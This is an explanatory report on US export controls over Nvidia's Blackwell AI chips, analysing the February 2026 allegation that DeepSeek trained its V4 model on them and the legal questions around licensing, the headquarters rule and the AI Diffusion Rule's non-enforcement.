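# US export controls on Nvidia Blackwell chips and the allegation that DeepSeek broke them

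## What the official alleged, and the system of rules behind it

The United States uses export controls to limit which advanced AI chips companies may supply to China. Under these rules, a supplier needs the government's permission before certain goods go to certain places or people. The rules cover the Blackwell generation of data-centre processors, made by the American company Nvidia. In February 2026 the US government was not allowing any of these processors to go to China. On 23 February a senior Trump administration official alleged that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, had trained its next model on them.

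Early in 2025, DeepSeek released models that rivalled the best American ones, and officials in Washington began to worry that China could catch up despite the chip restrictions. If the new allegation was true, one explanation for China's progress was that restricted chips were getting through.

### The allegation

*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (Reuters, 2026) reports the claims of an official it does not name. The official said flatly that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwell chips, but said only that the chips were "likely" clustered at the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official also said the US government believed that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. The official added that the model had probably relied on distillation, which means training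 a model with the help of a stronger model's outputs, but that is a separate complaint that does not concern how DeepSeek obtained the chips.

The official would not say how the government knew this, how DeepSeek had got the chips, or what the news meant for a decision then pending on whether to let DeepSeek buy the H200, an older and weaker Nvidia chip. The official did say that US policy is that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China."

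An early version of the story, which Arab News carried, called the news "not previously reported". The fuller version is more careful. In it Reuters acknowledged that the technology publication The Information had already reported that DeepSeek smuggled chips into China, and presented its own news as the US government's confirmation. "Confirmation" is a generous word for it. An unnamed official who will not describe the evidence adds the government's word to the earlier report, which counts for something, but adds nothing that an outsider can check. The prediction about removed indicators makes checking harder still, since a model with no trace of Blackwell in it would fit the official's account and would equally fit a model that had never run on Blackwell. (Traces did turn up later in the year, in Chinese models generally, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese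 AI Models* (2026).)

Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department, which runs the controls, responded to Reuters. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" and the politicising of trade, but did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips. The next day a Reuters correspondent asked the foreign ministry in Beijing whether the claim was accurate and whether a Chinese firm could use Blackwell chips without violating the controls. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned" and referred to China's known position on American chip exports, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026). Mao neither confirmed nor denied the claim, and did not answer the question about lawful use.

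In a second Reuters story, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the official dropped the earlier "likely" and said the cluster was in mainland China. The official also said that DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had trained the model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The same story reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks' early access to the model so that they could tune their software for it, but had given Nvidia none. Developers usually show Nvidia a major model before release, and DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers. Reuters could not establish the reason for the change. It might be concealment, but it might as easily be industrial policy, which is how one analyst in the story explained it.

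The first story says that the training "could represent a violation of U.S. export controls", and the second says that it "appears to violate" them. Two former White House officials quoted by Reuters treated smuggling or a violation as established, but Reuters did not make that claim itself. Neither story identifies a regulation, a sale, a shipment, or a person or company that might face a charge. The official described chips at work in a data centre but did not say how they got there.

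The February report had expected the model "as soon as next week", but it arrived about two months later. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices and with ‘full support’*, reported its release in preview on 24 April 2026 as DeepSeek V4. The official is not on record as using that name, but the second Reuters story calls the forthcoming model V4, and DeepSeek had no other flagship on the way. V4 comes in two sizes, Pro and the smaller Flash. Baptista reported that, hours after the release, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of Flash's training. That claim does not rule out the use of other chips for the rest of Flash's training or for Pro.

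### Blackwell, Hopper and the need for many chips

Hopper and Blackwell are successive generations of Nvidia's graphics processors, chips that do very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Hopper came out in 2022 and includes the H100, the H200, and the H800 and H20, which have reduced performance and were made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek's earlier R1 model used H800s, according to a congressman's letter described in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Blackwell followed at the end of 2024. Its data-centre products are the B200 and B300, and the GB200 and GB300, which combine those processors with an Nvidia central processor. Nvidia designs the chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, which affects how far American law applies to them. Nvidia also sells gaming and workstation cards under the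 Blackwell name.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while it works through an enormous quantity of text. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives the sizes. The Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

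6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A single chip that sustained a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 300 years for that, and two thousand such chips would need about eight weeks. Those figures cover only the main training run, not failed attempts or the later stages in which developers refine a model. Memory is a second constraint. At one byte per parameter, the model alone fills 1.6 terabytes, far more than any one of these chips can hold. Developers therefore spread the model over many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly over fast connections. *DeepSeek-V4* devotes much of its engineering discussion to hiding the time this exchange takes.

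This is why the official spoke of a cluster, and why the generation of the chip matters, since doing the same work with faster chips takes fewer of them and less electricity. If Blackwells did most of the work on V4-Pro, DeepSeek must have had the use of at least hundreds of them, and more probably thousands. Somebody would have had to sell those chips, build them into servers, move them and install them, and export control law is mostly about those steps.

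### The Export Administration Regulations

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the current controls. It gives the President authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in order to restrict exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the controls apply to exports from the United States, re-exports (shipments of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (a change of user or use within one foreign country), "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons".

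The rules applied in practice are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them and decides on licences under them. The regulations are older than the 2018 Act. Their introductory chapter, BIS's *Part 730*, still named a 1979 statute as their main basis in its July 2025 text, and said that when that statute lapsed, presidents kept the regulations in force by emergency order. The 2018 Act made such orders unnecessary.

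The EAR can cover a foreign-made product, such as a chip manufactured in Taiwan, if it contains more than a minimum share of controlled American content, or if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. According to the same chapter, some actions count as exports although few people would call them that, such as returning foreign equipment to its own country after a repair in the United States.

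The central document is the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of items that BIS has singled out for control. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number and describes its items by technical parameters rather than brand name. BIS says the list's detail gives exporters "precise, objective criteria", so a company can usually work out for itself how its product is classified.

A licence is BIS's authorisation for a transaction that would otherwise be unlawful. Most trade never needs one, and *Part 730* describes four ways in which the need can arise:

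- The item is on the control list, and the rules for that entry require a licence for the country of destination.
- The use or the user is of a kind that the regulations restrict, for instance because of a link to weapons proliferation.
- The destination is under a broad embargo, as Cuba is, and virtually everything sent there needs a licence.
- Somebody goes ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation is about to occur, or against the terms of an order or licence.

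US export controls on China are narrower than those on Cuba. Ordinary goods routinely go to China without a licence, but China is on a separate list of countries under a US arms embargo, and the chip rules use that list to decide which destinations get the strictest treatment.

### What the word "ban" runs together

News reports on the allegation refer to banned chips and to controls that "bar" shipments. These terms are fair shorthand for the outcome, but they combine three questions that are separate under the regulations and can have different answers.

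**Is the item controlled?** This depends on the item's technical properties and whether it is covered by the EAR. Its destination does not matter at this stage. A Blackwell data-centre chip in a Texas warehouse is a controlled item, although nobody needs an export licence to keep it there or sell it to another Texas firm.

Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The regulations also contain licence exceptions, which let a transaction go ahead without an application if it meets set conditions. In 2020, about 98 per cent by value of the listed dual-use technology that the United States exported to China went there without a licence.

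BIS publishes policies for reviewing licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, it normally refuses them. Under case-by-case review, it considers each application without presuming the outcome. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe the presumption of denial as "effectively barring" exports. Most of the talk of a ban comes from this presumption, but it is a policy for reviewing applications, and BIS can change it without changing the control list or the licence requirement.

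On 15 January 2026, weeks before the allegation, BIS issued a rule that changed how it reviews applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China. It had previously presumed denial for the H200, but would now decide case by case if certain conditions were met. The press reported that Chinese firms could now buy the H200. Each sale still needed a licence, though BIS was now more likely to grant one. Each licence also covers only particular sales, so a chip that BIS has allowed into China isn't available to every Chinese buyer. When The Standard ran the second Reuters story, H20 shipments had been allowed to resume months earlier, but it was still unclear whether DeepSeek had approval to buy any.

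The official's remark that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China" describes licensing policy. It makes it very unlikely that anyone held a licence to send DeepSeek a Blackwell, but it does not identify a violation. The offence is carrying out a transaction that needed a licence without having one, whether or not BIS would have granted it. To show an offence, an investigator would have to know which Blackwell product was involved, who supplied it to whom, where it travelled from and to, and on what date, because the rules in force on that date apply.

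The Information's sources described chips that passed through countries where their sale was permitted, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). A lawful sale in one of those countries does not authorise a later shipment to China. Training a model on the chips is not itself an export. If the official was right that the chips were in Inner Mongolia, they crossed into China at some point, and the case for a violation starts from that crossing.

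## Why a Blackwell chip needed a licence for China, and why BIS would refuse it

A Blackwell chip can reach China without entering the United States. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, another company may build it into a server elsewhere in Asia, and a distributor in a third country may sell the server into China. Anyone alleging that this last sale broke US law has to show that the EAR applied to the chip, that it fell under a controlled classification, that supplying it to China needed a licence, and that nobody had one.

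### How American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

For foreign-made chips, BIS relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule, which brings goods made abroad with controlled American technology under the EAR. Section 734.9 contains several versions of this rule, including one for advanced computing in paragraph (h). BIS says this version covers a foreign-made item only if it meets both a product test and a destination test.

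To pass the product test, the item must be on a short list that includes the chips in ECCN 3A090 and the computers in ECCN 4A090. It must also have one of these two links to American technology:

- It is the direct product of technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR and has one of the listed classification numbers.
- It comes from a plant outside the United States, and the plant, or a "major component" of it, is the direct product of listed American technology or software. Any equipment essential to production counts as a major component, including testing equipment.

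Either link to American technology is enough to bring a chip under US export controls, and a Blackwell chip almost certainly has both. Nvidia's design data for a 3A090 chip is controlled American technology, and TSMC's plants use American equipment. The share of American parts in the finished chip makes no difference here.

The destination test depends on what the supplier knows about where the item is going. In the November 2024 text, given in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), the destination had to be in one of three groups of countries, all of which include China, or the customer had to be a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. By February 2026 the text read "any location worldwide". That wording came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had announced it would not enforce. A chip bound for China meets the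 test under either version.

Passing both tests brings the chip under the EAR, but does not settle whether the supplier needs a licence.

Since January 2025, the rules have also required chip manufacturers such as TSMC to presume that any advanced processor they ship is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption in a few specified ways, such as with a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that BIS accepts as reliable. BIS introduced the presumption after finding that some customers had misrepresented what their designs could do.

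### How BIS measures a chip

ECCN 3A090 describes chips by two numbers, total processing performance and performance density. The definitions in force in February 2026 are in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole entry. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

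MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Training or running a neural network consists mostly of these steps. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the datasheet. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for that.

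BIS has rules to stop manufacturers from choosing the figure that suits them. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The calculation uses the highest "dense" speed that the manufacturer claims. Dense speed excludes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed by letting the chip skip some of the zeros.

Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) lists the 8-bit speed of a machine with eight B200 chips as 72 petaFLOPS with sparsity and 36 without. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second. For one chip:

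36,000 trillion operations a second ÷ 8 chips = 4,500 trillion

4,500 × 8 bits = a TPP of 36,000

At 4-bit precision, the machine's dense speed is 72 petaFLOPS, or 9,000 trillion operations per second per chip, and 9,000 × 4 is again 36,000.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. ECCN 3A090 combines the two numbers as follows:

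- **3A090.a** covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b** covers a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

The density tests are there for smaller chips. Without them, a manufacturer could divide a powerful design into chips that each scored below the 4,800 TPP threshold and sell the customer more of them. The tests don't matter for the B200, whose TPP is seven and a half times the threshold.

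The table compares it with the other chips in this dispute. "Reported" figures come directly from a manufacturer's or reported specification, and "computed" figures are calculated from one.

| Chip | TPP | TPP ÷ 4,800 | Memory bandwidth, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 (computed) | 7.5 | 8,000 (computed) |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 (computed) | 11 to 12.5 | 8,000 (reported) |
| H200 | about 16,000 (computed) | 3.3 | about 4,750 (computed) |
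| H20 | 2,368 (computed) | 0.5 | 4,000 (reported) |
| B30A | about 27,000 to 30,000 (computed) | about 6 | about 4,000 (computed) |

The B200 and H200 figures are Nvidia's totals for eight-chip systems, divided by eight. The B300's bandwidth comes from *B300 vs B200* by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. The B300's TPP is a range because Nvidia sells the chip in more than one version. On the standard eight-chip board, each B300 has a dense 4-bit speed of 13,500 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 54,000. The GB300 version draws more power and reaches 15,000 trillion, according to the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, for a TPP of 60,000.

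The B30A is a proposed Blackwell chip for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* said it would have one processing die, about half the B300's computing performance and half its memory. The B30A figures in the table, including bandwidth, are half the B300's, so their accuracy depends on that report.

The H20's usual specification of 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which 3A090.b begins. Its density is about 2.9, also below the 3.2 limit. Nvidia plainly designed the chip to stay below these limits. It has about 15 per cent of the H200's computing performance but more than 80 per cent of its memory bandwidth, which determines how quickly a chip can generate text with a trained model. ECCN 3A090 sets no bandwidth limit for processors.

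Published comparisons can make these chips look further above the control threshold than the table does. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, an Institute for Progress paper that argues against such sales, puts the B30A at more than 18 times the threshold, and the think tank elsewhere puts the H200 at almost ten times. Those multiples are correct only if the threshold is 1,600, the lowest TPP at which a very dense chip is controlled. Against a threshold of 4,800, the B30A's TPP is about six times the threshold and the H200's about three. All the chips in the table except the H20 are controlled whichever threshold is used.

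The 4,800 threshold dates from the first chip rule, in October 2022. It was just low enough to catch the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, which scores 4,992. At that time the control applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing performance but had a slower connection, so Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

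BIS closed that gap a year later. In its history of the controls, BIS said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore replaced the old criteria with the present ones, under which connection speed no longer mattered. They took effect on 17 November 2023, about a year before the first Blackwell data-centre chips shipped, so a company could never lawfully send a B200 to China without a licence.

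The controls also cover servers that contain Blackwell chips. Companies usually buy the B200 on a board with seven others or inside a finished machine. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain a 3A090 chip and, like 3A090, is divided into .a and .b. Some machines already fall under other entries on the control list, for instance because of their encryption functions. In October 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine such entries to cover these machines, using the same chip thresholds.

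### The licence requirement for China

The licence requirement is in section 742.6 of the EAR, reproduced as *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules. Paragraph (a)(6)(iii) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer 3A090.a chips and 4A090.a computers to or within any destination. The AI Diffusion Rule also introduced this worldwide scope. The older requirement covered the three country groups that include China, and BIS confirmed in February 2025 that it remained in effect. Chips in 3A090.b also need a licence for China.

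The words "to or within" extend the licence requirement to transfers of chips already in China. If one company there passes a Blackwell server to another, that in-country transfer needs its own licence.

The legal reason for the control is "regional stability", and a licence is required whether or not the buyer is military. A seller would therefore have needed one to supply DeepSeek, a commercial company that makes chatbots.

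In January 2025, BIS published a version of the 3A090 table that applied the regional stability control to the entire entry "except 3A090.a", which, read literally, exempted the most powerful chips. BIS corrected the table on 11 February and explained that section 742.6 already contained the licence requirement.

**The end-use rule.** Section 744.23 instead depends on what the buyer will do with an item. One part of it requires a licence when a supplier knows that certain items, including chips too weak to fall under 3A090, will go into a supercomputer in China. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaFLOPS of computing power at single precision (32-bit numbers), or 100 at double precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Nvidia rates eight B200s at 0.6 petaFLOPS at single precision, so about 2,700 B200s in that space would qualify. A cluster able to train DeepSeek V4-Pro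 in a couple of months could easily be that large.

This rule adds little for a B200, because a seller needed a licence to export one to China anyway. It matters more for weaker chips. Anyone may sell those to China individually, but a supplier may not knowingly provide them for a machine of that size.

**Licence exceptions.** An exception would have let a seller ship without applying to BIS, but none of them fitted. When the controls began, only three were open for the newly controlled items, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide. They concern replacement parts and servicing, government users, and certain kinds of software and technology. BIS has since added others, and the 3A090 entry lists which apply:

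- The exception for shipments of limited value is not available, so even a single chip needs a licence.
- Notified Advanced Computing, under which an exporter gives BIS advance notice, can cover a 3A090.a chip only if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. The B200 is a data-centre product.
- Three more exceptions came with the AI Diffusion Rule, for sales that BIS considered to carry a low risk of diversion. They do not extend to buyers in China.

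That left an application for a licence as the only lawful way to supply a Blackwell data-centre chip to China.

### Why BIS would have refused

Section 742.6(b)(10) sets the review policy for these applications. Until January 2026, BIS presumed denial of applications to supply any 3A090.a chip to China. Its rule of 15 January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved some chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter must meet further conditions. All other applications to supply 3A090.a chips to China stayed under the presumption of denial.

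The H200 is below both limits, and BIS names it as an example of what the new policy covers. The B200 exceeds the TPP limit by about 70 per cent and the bandwidth limit by about 23 per cent, and the B300 exceeds the TPP limit by even more. The B30A would meet the bandwidth limit, if the reports about it are right, but exceed the TPP limit. The limits therefore exclude these products without BIS needing to mention Blackwell.

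Because the regulations set a presumption of denial rather than a prohibition, BIS could have granted a licence for a Blackwell chip in February 2026 without changing them, if it had decided that a particular sale warranted one.

The administration could also relax the policy itself easily, as the January rule showed. BIS filed that rule on 13 January, and it took effect two days later. Congress did not vote on it, and BIS held no public consultation beforehand because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual procedure. The Act lets the executive decide which goods to control and how strictly, and it does not mention Blackwell or any other chip.

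BIS could have given the B200 the same treatment as the H200 just by publishing a similar rule with higher limits, such as 40,000 for TPP and 9,000 for bandwidth. It could also have raised the thresholds in 3A090 itself, which would have removed the licence requirement as well. Congress could prevent either step by setting limits in a statute, but no such statute was in force when the official spoke.

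### The Blackwell products that could go to China

Nvidia made some of its other Blackwell cards specifically for China, and they are a useful test of what the ban covered.

A note to 3A090 excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, exceeds that limit. Its advertised 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations a second include sparsity, so the dense figure is 1,676 trillion and the TPP is about 6,700. An exporter could send it to China only with a licence or by notifying BIS under the Notified Advanced Computing exception.

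Nvidia made the RTX 5090D for Chinese customers, with an advertised speed of 2,375 trillion operations per second. The same arithmetic gives a TPP of 4,750, which is 50 below the limit. When the card went on sale in China in January 2025, the published rules did not require a licence for an ordinary sale there.

The 5090D's exclusion depends partly on how Nvidia markets it. Its processor measures about 750 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.3, above the 5.92 at which 3A090.a applies to a data-centre chip. If Nvidia had marketed the same card for data centres, it would have needed a licence.

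The RTX 5090D's position became less clear in April 2025, when BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20 and other chips with comparable bandwidth. BIS can impose requirements on individual companies in this way, and because the letters are not public, the published regulations alone can't settle whether the 5090D needed a licence. Press reports put the new limit on memory bandwidth at 1,400 gigabytes a second, and the 5090D has 1,792. In August 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090D V2, with less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344. If the reported limit is right, the original card needed a licence from April and the V2 did not.

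The RTX Pro 6000D is a harder case because it is a server card for running AI models, so the exclusion for gaming and workstation products would not cover it. If it uses the same 750-square-millimetre processor as the gaming cards, its TPP has to be below 2,400 to avoid 3A090.b, which is about half the 5090D's TPP and a fifteenth of the B200's. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the card would comply with the export controls, and Reuters gave its bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes a second, just inside the reported limit. On those figures, the sales were lawful under American rules. Nvidia planned to deliver the first small batches in September 2025, but that same month the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the card.

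So a Chinese company could legally own a Blackwell product in February 2026, and the official's statement that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China" was true only of the data-centre chips. Training its model on the legal products would have been an odd choice for DeepSeek. A 5090D has 32 gigabytes of memory, so DeepSeek would have needed 50 of them just to hold V4-Pro at one byte per parameter, and the cards lack the fast direct links of Nvidia's data-centre systems. The end-use rule would also have been an obstacle, because each card performs about 105 trillion single-precision operations a second, and about 1,900 of them in one hall count as a supercomputer under the EAR. A supplier who knew of that plan would have needed a licence.

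Reuters described the chip in the allegation as Nvidia's best, which suggests the B200 or B300 family, but the official did not name a model.

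## Chinese-owned buyers and rented chips outside China

A Chinese company can train a model on Blackwell chips without bringing any of them to China. It can have a subsidiary buy servers for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, or rent time on someone else's servers there. Its engineers in Beijing would do the same work over the internet either way. But in February 2026 the two arrangements had very different legal consequences for whoever supplied the chips.

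Press reports in 2026 described a Blackwell cluster in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. That description alone does not show whether anyone broke the rules. If a ByteDance subsidiary bought the chips, the seller needed a licence. If a Malaysian-owned company bought them and rented computing time to ByteDance, BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement on the sale, and the rental did not normally need a licence.

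### The headquarters rule

The first chip controls, in October 2022, depended mainly on where a chip was going. A supplier needed a licence to send an A100 to Shanghai, but not to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

BIS closed that route on 17 November 2023 with section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. After that, a supplier needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the company was located. Group D:5 is the arms-embargo list, which includes China. The rule covered all items in ECCNs 3A090.a, 3A090.b, 4A090.a and 4A090.b, as well as the related ".z" items.

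This headquarters rule is an end-user control, which depends on who receives the item, whereas a destination control depends on the country the item goes to. The 2023 rules did not require a licence for Malaysia, so a Malaysian-owned data centre there could buy H100s without one, but a Chinese-owned data centre next door could not.

The "ultimate parent" is the company at the top of the chain of ownership, so a seller has to look beyond the customer's address and immediate owner. BIS has never settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. According to *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters raised that question when the rule first came out, and BIS has since made the answer less clear by using the plural "ultimate parent companies". The answer would matter for a joint venture between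 a Chinese group and a Malaysian one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its non-enforcement

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into three tiers, and put controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain AI models.

The rule also changed the headquarters rule for the most powerful chips. BIS removed 3A090.a and 4A090.a items from section 744.23(a)(3) and relied instead on the new worldwide licence requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). This made sense at the time, because a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers adds nothing if a supplier already needs a licence to send a B200 to anyone in any country. The worldwide requirement did not cover the weaker chips in 3A090.b, so they remained under the headquarters rule in section 744.23(a)(3).

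Exporters did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule, would issue a replacement later, and would not enforce the rule in the meantime.

A press release does not change the regulations, and BIS did not formally amend them for 18 months afterwards. Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm, noted in mid-2026 that BIS had still not removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. In February 2026, then, the published text still required a licence to send a B200 to any country. BIS had promised not to enforce part of that requirement but had not clearly explained which part.

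### Whether this left a gap in February 2026

Exporters had asked BIS whether it was still enforcing the 2023 headquarters rule when a Chinese-owned company outside China bought the most powerful chips. "The answer is yes," BIS wrote on 31 May 2026 in its one-page *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS explained that the headquarters rule was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and that it had suspended only what the newer rule added. A follow-up, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

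Critics took the guidance as an admission that a gap had existed for a year. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called it "a HUGE problem" and said that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries without licences, "very likely at scale", according to NewsX's *Why US Suddenly Blocked Nvidia AI Chips From Reaching Chinese Firms Worldwide*. Some administration officials also worried that companies such as Alibaba could have bought the chips "legally and without a licence" in most countries outside China, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026).

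The critics have a reasonable textual argument. After January 2025, section 744.23(a)(3) no longer covered a B200. Selling one to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia required a licence only under the worldwide requirement in section 742.6, which the AI Diffusion Rule had created and BIS had said it would not enforce. That requirement did not single out Chinese-owned buyers, so a reader of the regulations could not have found the distinction that BIS described in May 2026.

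The critics' reading has two consequences that count against it. First, the worldwide requirement had also replaced the older requirement for China itself, so if BIS had stopped enforcing the whole provision, it would have stopped enforcing the licence requirement for a B200 sent directly to Beijing, which nobody seems to have believed. Both sides therefore have to accept that BIS suspended only part of the provision, and the most natural candidate is the part that was new in 2025. Second, a supplier would have needed a licence to sell a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore a weaker 3A090.b chip, but not to sell it a B200. BIS has made drafting mistakes of that kind before, but it's hard to believe that it wanted this result.

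BIS says in its guidance that it had announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule's "new compliance requirements". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes BIS's press release more broadly, as announcing "the non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion rule". An exporter who understood it as GAO did could honestly have concluded that BIS had suspended every provision that existed only because of that rule, including the one that by then contained the headquarters rule.

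Trade lawyers mostly accept BIS's conclusion but not its suggestion that the position had been clear. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance closes "an ambiguity created by the AI Diffusion Rule rollback". Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) says that the May 2025 announcement changed none of the older licence requirements, but that "industry-wide confusion" about it may have led companies to violate them inadvertently.

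### "Legally" and "without being punished"

Separating the law from its enforcement resolves much of the dispute. An agency can choose not to pursue violations of a regulation, but the regulation still applies until the agency amends it. Under the published text, selling B200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia required a licence in February 2026, whichever reading of the press release is right. The critics may be right that BIS had given the impression it would not act against such sales, but sales made without a licence would still have been unlawful.

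Stanciuc's article confuses the two. It calls the purchases legal, but says they were possible because enforcement "had not consistently followed the chips to the parent company", which describes weak enforcement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a critical brief from a Washington research institute, calls the same situation a loophole, but also says that American firms had sold the chips "illicitly" and that Chinese firms had procured them "unlawfully". If the sales were unlawful, the failure was in enforcement and communication. The brief's title also overstates the guidance, in which BIS did not admit to any failure.

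The table sets out the position for four transactions in February 2026, leaving aside licence exceptions.

| Transaction | Licence needed under the published text? | BIS's position, as it later explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of B200 servers to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Yes | Not enforced |
| Sale of the same servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes | Enforced |
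| Shipment of the servers from Malaysia to China | Yes | Enforced |
| Rental of computing time on the servers to a company in China | Generally no | Generally outside the EAR |

In the first row, even a sale with no Chinese involvement needed a licence on paper, and suppliers who went ahead without one were relying on a press release. On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and BIS had not sent this one. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) inferred that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect", while Baker McKenzie saw no practical change for exporters. They can both be right, since Pillsbury was describing the law and Baker McKenzie was describing what a company could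 expect BIS to do.

A supplier that sold to a Chinese subsidiary during that year would presumably argue that BIS had not given it fair warning. The argument would be much stronger if BIS had told the supplier in writing that it didn't need a licence. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asked BIS on 17 July 2026 for any such letters or advisory opinions it had sent companies since the May 2025 announcement. If they exist, they would be better evidence of what BIS meant at the time than guidance it wrote a year later.

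In her letter, Warren also identified a related problem that the guidance did not address. The presumption that TSMC and other manufacturers must apply to advanced processors does not itself require a licence, and it relied on the worldwide licence requirement. Warren argued that without that requirement, a manufacturer could again make chips for an intermediary in a third country that was secretly acting for a Chinese company, as TSMC did when Huawei ordered chips through a shell company. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that supplying a Chinese front company would violate the controls. That is consistent with the headquarters rule, but the rule helps only if someone discovers who is behind the front company.

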